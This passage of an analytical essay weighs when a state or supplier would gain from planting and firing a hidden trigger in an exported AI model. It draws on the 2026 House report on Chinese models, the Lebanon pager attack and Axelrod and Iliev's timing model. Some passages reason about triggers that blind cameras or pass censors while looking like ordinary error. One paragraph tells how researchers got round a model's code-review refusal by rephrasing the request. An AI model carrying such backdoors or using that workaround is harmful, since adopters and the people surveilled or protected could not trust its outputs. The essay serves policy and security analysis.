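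### The House report and the customers who stayed

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation, with 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, these include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and ending the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. The committees also want an American programme to develop competitive open-weight models.

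The committees warned that ordinary tests might miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds this part of the report vague and notes that any AI system has hidden risks. He is right that the warning doesn't distinguish Chinese models from others. But the recommendations show that a government could shut an exporter out of the whole federal market over a risk that nobody has demonstrated.

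Businesses behaved differently. On OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to different models, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of American usage in August 2026, measured in tokens. Uren adds that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The 60% figure may understate use of open-weight models because it leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own computers, or it may overstate use because OpenRouter's customers shop around.

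Most of the companies that the House committees questioned had kept their Chinese models. Airbnb used Qwen for customer service, and its chief executive called it "fast and cheap", according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. DoorDash told the committees that it treated the models' output as untrusted and checked the model files against their cryptographic fingerprints, but the fingerprint check wouldn't reveal a trigger planted before release.

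Cursor, a programming tool whose maker had built its own coding model on Kimi, was the exception. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor planned to "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX had bought the company in August and was developing its own Grok models, so Cursor had a replacement available and a commercial reason to use it. Despite this and months of congressional investigation, Cursor promised only to explore a phase-out.

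### Does a low price outlast a scandal?

A supplier could conclude that customers complain about security and then buy whatever is cheap and works, and there is plenty of evidence for that view. In November 2026, an Israeli security company tested how well seven models find flaws in websites. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws, more than any rival, at $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, while the American models cost between $9.54 and $31.85, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. These prices exclude some running costs. Price has also driven demand for Chinese models in Russia.

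In July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that distributes open-weight models, used a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the safety rules of American models got in the way, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but points out that a ban would have deprived Hugging Face of its defence. An organisation under attack will often accept a possible backdoor if the model helps it stop the attack.

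Some customers also stay because they don't know what they are using. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research which found that a country-of-origin label can hide the older models a product is derived from. Luria says that Thomson Reuters' own model is derived from Qwen and that Harvey, a legal AI company, built its new model on Kimi. If somebody found a trigger in Qwen, a company might keep running it under another name for months. That would slow the loss of users but also spread the scandal to companies that had never knowingly bought from Alibaba.

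All these customers, however, have reacted only to suspicion. Nobody has yet shown them that their supplier planted a trigger, and customers who tolerate somewhat weaker code might not tolerate deliberate sabotage. In an earlier case, a House committee warned in 2012 about Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Small American carriers kept buying the equipment for years because it was cheap and worked, until the government stepped in. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

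Police forces and censors are more like the federal government than like Airbnb, because they buy for national security and can obey an order to switch suppliers whatever it costs. Beijing showed with Cisco how quickly a government can remove a supplier from its purchasing list. If a trigger were discovered, a supplier of surveillance systems would therefore probably lose most of its government customers in the target country, and probably some in other countries that feared the same treatment. It might keep most of its private customers. A specialist such as NtechLab would suffer most, because its face-recognition business depends on police forces and similar buyers. A company like Alibaba could lose every police contract and still have millions of other users.

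### America's programme to export AI

The United States is trying to sell AI to foreign governments as a complete package. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export programme for groups of companies that jointly offer chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

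Selling a model in a package with other technology would increase the harm to exporters if a trigger were discovered. A government that found one in the language model would have reason to distrust the camera software, cloud service and chips that came with it, even if different companies made them. It might keep the chips and run another model on them, which would limit the damage to the hardware maker. But it would be much less likely to buy the next package, and other governments in the programme would start searching their own packages for triggers.

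The programme also depends more on trust than Chinese exports do. If an American model costs many times more than a Chinese one of similar quality, customers need another reason to choose it. Booz Allen recommends making "trusted American AI models the global default". Proof that Washington had planted a trigger would destroy that trust, and the American model would still be more expensive. A Chinese supplier that competes mainly on price has less to lose if a trigger is found in its model.

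Washington gave foreign customers a reason for doubt in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two Claude models. The supposed danger, according to the security researcher Kate Moussouris (quoted in Willison 2026), was that researchers had got round Fable 5's refusal to review some code for security problems by asking it to "fix this code" and turning the results into test scripts. Although the order and its end were public, a foreign ministry that lost a service for almost three weeks over such a workaround might well wonder what Washington would do in a serious quarrel.

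### Who pays for a discovered trigger

The exporter loses money first. Cisco lost orders because of an NSA operation that it says it knew nothing about, and the NSA didn't have to answer to Cisco's shareholders. Other firms from the same country lose sales next, as Apple's disappearance from the Chinese purchasing list suggests. The state that ordered the operation bears only part of the financial loss.

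An example with invented numbers shows how small that part can be. Suppose a firm sells $10 billion of AI abroad and loses 20% of it after the discovery of a trigger, while its national competitors sell $30 billion and lose 5%. Together they lose $3.5 billion in sales. If 30% of sales is profit and the state taxes profit at 20%, the treasury loses

*$3.5 billion × 0.3 × 0.2 = $210 million*

or six cents for each dollar of lost sales. The state would also lose some taxes on wages, and a share of its influence over countries that switched suppliers. But an intelligence service that plans the operation has no export targets to meet, and may count none of this.

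A state could compensate the firm. In the example, the firm itself loses $600 million a year in profit, which a large government could afford. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the compromised random-number generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied ever agreeing to weaken a product. Such a payment leaves records and means more people know about the arrangement. It also doesn't compensate the firm's competitors, who would lose sales without having been told why they were at risk.

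The NSA could alter Cisco's routers without Cisco's help because it had the boxes for a few hours. Altering an open-weight model this way would be harder, since customers can check the downloaded file against the developer's published fingerprint. The state would therefore need the developer's cooperation or an agent inside the company. Chambers' protest and Nvidia's campaign against kill switches suggest that an American developer that knew about the plan would have strong reasons to refuse.

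In China, the interests of firm and state are closer. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with support from state funds and state-owned shareholders. China's 2017 intelligence law also obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so a developer could hardly refuse a request to plant a trigger. But if the trigger were discovered, Beijing would bear more of the loss itself. A free download earns Alibaba nothing directly, and its value to the state is the worldwide influence that Beijing has told its AI industry to build. Discovery would put that influence at risk just as some Chinese developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate paid licences.

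When one country's firms lose sales, another country's firms usually gain them. After the Chinese government dropped Cisco from its purchasing list, Chinese suppliers filled almost all the new places on it. Huawei was one of Cisco's main Chinese competitors, so the NSA's operation may have helped a company that the US government was trying to keep out of American networks.

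## When a single use is worth its cost: the exploding pagers and a worked calculation

On 17 and 18 September 2024, thousands of pagers and walkie-talkies exploded across Lebanon. Most belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Iran-backed party and armed group. Israel had secretly built the devices and sold them to the group. The attack is the best-documented recent case of a supplier hiding something in a product and then having to decide when to use it. A supplier with a trigger in an exported AI model would face a similar decision and would probably also get only one attempt.

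### Long preparation and a hurried decision

The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, began with walkie-talkies that contained hidden explosives. Two retired agents described the operation on American television (Superville, 2024, *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work*). They said it started ten years before the attack, and that Hezbollah never realised it was buying from Israel. In 2022, the Mossad learned that Hezbollah was also buying pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. It used shell companies, including one in Hungary, to trick Gold Apollo into selling a slightly larger pager with explosives inside.

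*Israeli Walkie-Talkie Bombs Tapped Hezbollah Communications for 9 Years Before Exploding* (2024), which summarises a Washington Post article, reports that the Mossad used the radios to listen to Hezbollah long before they exploded. The Mossad could keep listening for as long as nobody noticed, but it could detonate each radio only once.

According to a former Israeli official cited in Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024), Israel had planned to use the pagers as a surprise opening blow in an all-out war. Hezbollah then became suspicious, as The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* describes in its summary of a New York Times investigation based on about two dozen officials. Earlier in 2024, an Israeli drone had killed a Hezbollah technician who suspected that the radios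 contained explosives. On 11 September, Israel discovered that some devices had gone to Iran for inspection. Five days later, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu met his security chiefs to decide whether to "use it or lose it", and the pagers exploded the next day.

Netanyahu later gave much the same reason publicly. According to Ynetnews' *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*, he said that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for scanning, so he acted three weeks before the planned date, while the army still needed time to prepare.

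Fear of discovery probably hastened the decision, though there is some contrary evidence. Five days after the first explosions, Bob (2024), in *Hezbollah beeper blasts*, cited sources who denied that a sudden discovery had determined the timing. Netanyahu, who had an interest in appearing decisive, dates the warning to the third week of September, later than the New York Times does. But American officials told Axios about the fear of discovery within a day of the attack, before anyone had much time to refine the story.

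Israeli leaders have disagreed about whether Israel should have acted much earlier, and the dispute continues. Yoav Gallant, the defence minister at the time of the attack, says Israel should have detonated the devices on 11 October 2023, four days after Hamas attacked it. In a post on X reported by The Jerusalem Post, he said most of the radios were in storage by September 2024, so their explosions did little damage. Netanyahu replied that at most 150 pagers would have exploded in October 2023, compared with thousands a year later. Hezbollah fighters carried the pagers all the time but wore the radios mainly in battle. Waiting therefore made the radios less effective as a weapon and the pagers more effective.

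### What the attack achieved and whom it hurt

The explosions killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400 over the two days, according to SBS's *Benjamin Netanyahu approved pager attacks against Hezbollah, his office confirms*. Israel then bombed and invaded Lebanon, killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and agreed to a ceasefire in November. The Mossad's director, David Barnea, claimed that "a clear line" ran from the pagers to Nasrallah's death and the ceasefire, according to Ynetnews' *Lebanon pager explosions*. It's hard to separate the pagers' contribution from that of the huge bombing campaign. The pagers also didn't settle the conflict, since Hezbollah attacked Israel again in March 2026, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026).

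One of the retired agents said that the Mossad had tested the pagers on dummies to find an amount of explosive that would hurt only the person holding one. But that person wasn't always a fighter. The Arabic news site Khaberni (2026) describes a study in which doctors at the American University of Beirut found devastating injuries among noncombatants, especially women and children. Eye injuries were the most common, because people picked up the beeping pager and looked at the screen. Bayan Taha, who had given birth six weeks earlier, lost an eye when she picked up her husband's pager to ask him about the strange noise it was making.

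The attack also frightened people who had never owned a pager. *Nowhere to Hide*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes overwhelmed hospitals and people afraid to answer the phone. The second retired agent said that some Lebanese didn't dare switch on their air conditioners, and that Israel wanted them to feel vulnerable. This is fairly good evidence for Conti's claim that sabotage can destroy an adversary's confidence in its equipment. However, people fear an exploding pager far more than a camera that fails to recognise somebody, so an AI trigger would probably damage confidence much less.

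Buyers struggled to work out which devices were still safe. On 20 September, security sources in Beirut told The National (2024) that Hezbollah could keep using older pagers and radios, because they believed only the latest shipment contained explosives. They seem to have been wrong about the radios, as Hezbollah had bought about 15,000 rigged ones since 2015. Lebanon banned pagers and walkie-talkies from flights leaving Beirut. Reuters reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards told their members to stop using all communication devices while technicians inspected them. An adopter that found a trigger in one imported model might well likewise suspend every model from that supplier, including any with other triggers.

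### A pager for one customer and a model for everyone

Israel chose its customer, which the supplier of an open-weight model can't do. According to TWZ, a defence news site, Israel put explosives in more than 16,000 radios and sold them through shell companies at a price that looked good but not suspiciously so.

Israel also hid that it was the seller, and other countries' companies had to answer for the product. The pagers carried Gold Apollo's name. The radios carried the label of Icom, a Japanese company that said it had stopped making those models a decade earlier and that most of those still on sale were counterfeits, according to The Times of Israel's *Hezbollah was still distributing pagers hours before Tuesday blast*. An AI supplier, by contrast, sells under its own name and wants the customer to come back. Israel lost unusually little by being exposed, because it was already fighting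 Hezbollah, had no trade with it to lose, and acted partly to show what it could do.

The pagers also stayed as the Mossad had made them, whereas an adopter may retrain a model until its trigger no longer works. A pager could injure its owner on any day, but a trigger that blinds cameras is useful only on a day when somebody needs to avoid them. A supplier that had to use the trigger in a hurry would therefore risk wasting it.

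### Axelrod and Iliev's rule for waiting

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev of the University of Michigan worked out a general rule for decisions like Israel's. They consider an attacker that can exploit a hidden weakness in an opponent's computers and must decide each year whether to do so. The attacker knows the current stakes but can only estimate how likely larger stakes are in future years.

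The current stakes are *s*. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that the weapon will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it. *S* is the same chance if the attacker does use it. Axelrod and Iliev call *S* "stealth", although a weapon could also survive because the opponent notices the attack but is slow to fix the weakness. The discount factor, *w*, is about 0.9, so a gain next year is worth about 90% of the same gain today. *V* is the value of having a weapon that still works.

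Using the weapon now is worth *s + wSV*, the immediate gain plus the value of perhaps being able to use it again. Waiting is worth *wPV*. The attacker should therefore use it when

*s ≥ w(P − S)V*

The right-hand side is the loss the attacker should expect from using the weapon today instead of saving it. It is small if the weapon is likely to survive being used or likely to stop working soon anyway.

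Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a fair die, rolled each year to set the stakes from 1 to 6. If *P* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.4, the attacker gets the most value from the weapon by using it on any roll of 3 or higher. That value is 5.77, so the rule gives a minimum stake of *0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77*, or about 2.1, which agrees with their table. If *P* is 0.1 and *S* is 0.05, the attacker should use the weapon at once, even on a roll of 1.

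In international politics, a few events matter far more than all the others, so Axelrod and Iliev also consider stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If a weapon never survives use and *P* is still 0.8, the best policy under their rule is to wait for a 16 or a 32. With the ordinary die, the same weapon would be worth using on a 3. An intelligence service that expects one enormous crisis should therefore be much more patient than one that expects many moderate ones.

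The rule fits what Israel reportedly did. While the pagers seemed safe from discovery, *P* was high and waiting for a war made sense. When some of them went to Iran for inspection, *P* fell sharply and waiting no longer made sense. The model fits the argument between Gallant and Netanyahu less well, because it treats the stakes as independent of the attacker's preparations, while in Lebanon the possible gain also depended on how many devices people were carrying.

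### Three older cases of timing

A weapon can be used repeatedly if the target doesn't notice it. Stuxnet made Iran's centrifuges speed up in short bursts and hid the change from the control panel, so Iranian engineers had no obvious sign of an attack. It escaped detection for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev think its persistence was low, because somebody else might have found the four software flaws it depended on. That risk gave the attackers a reason to start using it early.

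Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was much less subtle. It spread to 30,000 workstations, and the company noticed promptly and finished the clean-up within four days. The attack's mistakes suggested haste, and Axelrod and Iliev suppose that Iran was hurrying to show it could respond to Stuxnet.

The most relevant case for an exporter is China's 2010 halt of rare earth sales to Japan, which involved no hacking. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare earth exports, stopped selling them to Japan's electronics and car makers. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used up a long-lasting means of pressure in a minor dispute.

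That conclusion now looks too strong. China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production for lack of magnets. Buyers evidently found it hard to replace a dominant supplier even after a warning. An AI supplier might keep its customers for the same reason if they had no affordable alternative, but replacing a downloaded model is normally much easier than opening a mine.

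### How soon a weapon expires

In *A Matter of Time*, Max Smeets argues that cyber weapons can cause harm for only a limited time, and that this sets them apart from other weapons. That time depends on the weakness they exploit, the attacker's access, the harmful code itself, and who the attacker and defender are. He thinks the time limit favours great powers. One reason may be that they can more easily replace weapons that expire. A state with a large AI laboratory could plant a new trigger in every major release, whereas a smaller state might have only one opportunity.

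Axelrod and Iliev's benchmark for persistence overstates how long an AI trigger would last. They cite research on flaws in two web browsers, in which other people independently found only about 3–5% of the flaws within three years. Ordinary retraining threatens a trigger much more than independent discovery does, as Zhan's experiment showed.

A weapon may also keep working briefly after its first use. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that a victim must detect the attack, find the weakness and prepare a repair, and that the attacker can strike the same or other targets in the meantime. A trigger phrase that works in one country's censorship system might therefore work in another's the following week. A date trigger would benefit less from this delay because it would go off everywhere at about the same time.

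### Speed, intensity and control

Waiting also sacrifices speed. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that covert operations of this kind can't be fast, intense and well controlled at once. Speed is the time from starting work to producing an effect. Intensity is how badly the operation harms each target and how many it reaches. Control is the attacker's ability to direct the system and limit the consequences. Reaching more systems, for instance, makes discovery more likely and raises the risk of hitting the wrong ones.

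Maschmeyer tests the theory on five disruptive cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. He argues that powerful, carefully prepared operations take so long that they are mostly useless in an urgent crisis and likely to be discovered too soon. Stuxnet took about five years to develop. It then spread far beyond its target, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it.

The pager operation partly supports his argument. It took years to prepare, was nearly discovered and injured bystanders. But once the devices were in place, Israel could set them off within a day of deciding to. A supplier's trigger would also be slow to prepare, and quick to activate if it responded to a phrase or a pattern. The supplier would struggle most with control, because the adopter retrains the model and strangers use copies of it.

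In Lawfare, Jason Healey disputed the theory's conclusion that these trade-offs leave cyber operations with only limited use. Maschmeyer replied that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. An article in War on the Rocks agrees that US Cyber Command gives up speed for control and intensity, but attributes this to how the organisation works rather than to the technology. If that is right, a better-organised state could reduce the delay, but it still couldn't plant a trigger in a model that a police force had already installed.

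### Adding the cost of exposure

Axelrod and Iliev count political damage as part of the gain or loss from using a weapon. In their model, if the opponent finds an unused weapon, the attacker loses only the chance to use it. An exporter can also lose customers over a trigger it never used. The extension below, which is not Axelrod and Iliev's, adds this loss. Its numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the parts fit together.

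Suppose that each year there is a chance *q* of a crisis in which using the trigger would be worth 1 to the supplier. Use always reveals the trigger, so *S* is zero, and exposure costs *K*. In a year without a crisis, somebody finds the trigger with chance *d*, which also costs *K*. It survives until the next year with chance *P*. Otherwise retraining quietly erases it, which costs nothing. The value of a working trigger is then

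*V = q(1 − K) + (1 − q)w(PV − dK)*

and solving for *V* gives

*V = [q(1 − K) − (1 − q)wdK] / [1 − (1 − q)wP]*

If *q* is 0.05, the supplier expects a suitable crisis about once in twenty years. With *w* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Exposure cost *K* | Value if *P* = 0.8 | Value if *P* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| 0.37 | about 0 | about 0 |
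| 0.5 | −0.056 | −0.024 |

Even if exposure would do the state no harm and the trigger persists well, the trigger is worth only about a sixth of a successful use, because it will probably never be used. When *P* is 0.8, the chance that a crisis comes while the trigger still works and is still secret is about 21%. The chance that the trigger is discovered first is about 40%, and the chance that it is quietly erased first is also about 40%. When *P* is 0.3, the chance of use falls to 7% and the chance of discovery to 13%.

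In both cases, discovery is nearly twice as likely as use. This is why the break-even value of *K* is the same, about 0.37, whatever the persistence. Heavy retraining removes many triggers before anyone can use them, but it also removes them before anyone can find them. It makes a good plan less valuable and a bad plan less harmful, without turning one into the other. The sign depends on how likely a crisis is, how likely discovery is and what exposure costs:

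*break-even K = q / [q + (1 − q)wd]*

The formula gives these break-even values for other assumptions:

| Yearly chance of a crisis | *d* = 1% | *d* = 5% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

A supplier that expects a crisis soon and thinks discovery very unlikely could accept a loss from exposure almost as large as the gain. A supplier that only wants insurance against a remote quarrel could accept hardly any loss. Nobody knows the value of *d* for a trigger in a model's weights. Claude Code's hidden check lasted only three months, but it was in ordinary software that users could take apart.

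The value of *K* also depends on whose losses the supplier counts. In the earlier invented example of lost exports, the treasury lost $210 million while the country's firms lost $1.05 billion in profit. If using the trigger successfully were worth $1 billion to the state, *K* would be 0.21 for an official who counted only the treasury's loss and 1.05 for one who counted the firms' profits. With the original assumptions, only the first official would plant the trigger.

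### When erasure isn't free

The assumption that the state loses nothing if retraining quietly erases the trigger is doubtful for an open-weight model. Investigators could still find the trigger in the public release, even if it is gone from the police force's copy.

If the chance of discovery stays at 10% a year after the police force has erased its own copy of the trigger, the useless trigger has an expected cost to the supplier of about 0.47*K* in present value. The break-even exposure cost falls from 0.37 to 0.28 when *P* is 0.8, and to 0.13 when *P* is 0.3. Persistence now also affects whether the trigger's expected value is positive, because an adopter that retrains heavily leaves the supplier with all of the risk and little chance of a benefit. The simpler result better fits a finished product with few copies, such as face-recognition software on a police server.

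### A trigger that is already in place

The calculation so far is about whether to plant a trigger. The decision changes once the model is released, because the supplier can't recall every copy. Even if the trigger is never used, somebody may still find it, so leaving it unused no longer avoids the harm from exposure.

Take the original assumptions again, with *P* at 0.8 and free erasure. A supplier who decides never to use the trigger should still expect a discounted exposure cost of

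*wdK / (1 − wP) = 0.09K / 0.28 ≈ 0.32K*

Using the trigger in a crisis brings *1 − K*, which is better than never using it as long as *K* is below about 1.47. A supplier with an exposure cost of 1.2 should therefore never have planted the trigger. But if an earlier government did, the supplier would lose 0.2 by using it in a crisis and about 0.39 on average by leaving it alone. Customers would probably punish a supplier more for blinding their cameras than for leaving a dormant trigger in them, so the real limit is likely lower than 1.47.

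A supplier has the most reason to use a trigger when discovery is imminent. If the adopter is certain to find the trigger next year, the supplier will lose nearly as much whether or not it uses it, so even a small gain can justify using it. Israel was in roughly this position in September 2024. But Israel had excellent intelligence about Hezbollah and could detonate the pagers at any time. An AI supplier might never learn that police engineers had started scanning its model, and it can't make a date trigger activate early.

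Triggering the failure in a hurry might also achieve almost nothing. If the supplier disabled a city's cameras on an ordinary day because it feared a scan the next day, there would be no crowd on the streets to benefit. The police would have bad data for a day, and they would then have a strong reason to change suppliers.

### Why a small blind spot may be reusable

A timed failure nearly always has an *S* close to zero, because everyone notices it and the adopter will probably keep the model off until it understands what happened.

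Selective blindness can be much harder to tell apart from ordinary error. In the earlier watchlist example, the system already missed about 100 people a day, so one more miss would give nobody a reason to investigate. Maschmeyer notes that saboteurs have long disguised their work as accidents, and Stuxnet's short bursts worked in a similar way. If *S* is almost as high as *P*, the right-hand side of Axelrod and Iliev's rule is close to zero, so the supplier has little reason to save the trigger for a major crisis.

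Suppose a blind spot is worth 0.05 a year to the supplier, for instance because it lets a courier pass the cameras. That is the same average gain as a crisis worth 1 with a 5% chance of occurring. If *x* is the chance that a year of use exposes the trigger, the blind spot is worth having as long as *K*, the loss from exposure, is below *0.05 / x*. That limit is 1 when *x* is 5% and 0.25 when *x* is 20%. The limit for a timed failure is 0.37, so the blind spot has the higher limit only if *x* is below about 14%.

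That may depend on how often people use it. If each use has a 1% chance of starting an investigation that finds the trigger, and the uses are independent, a courier who uses it once a month has about an 11% chance of exposing it within a year (*1 − 0.99¹²*). With weekly use, the chance is about 41%. Twenty people who wear the trigger every day would almost certainly expose it within the year, even if the police never thought to list the people the system kept missing.

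Retraining adds to the risk because it can weaken the trigger. The police may then match the courier's face on her fifth trip and wonder how she got through on the first four. A phrase that gets posts past the censors is even harder to reuse, because the censors can see it too.
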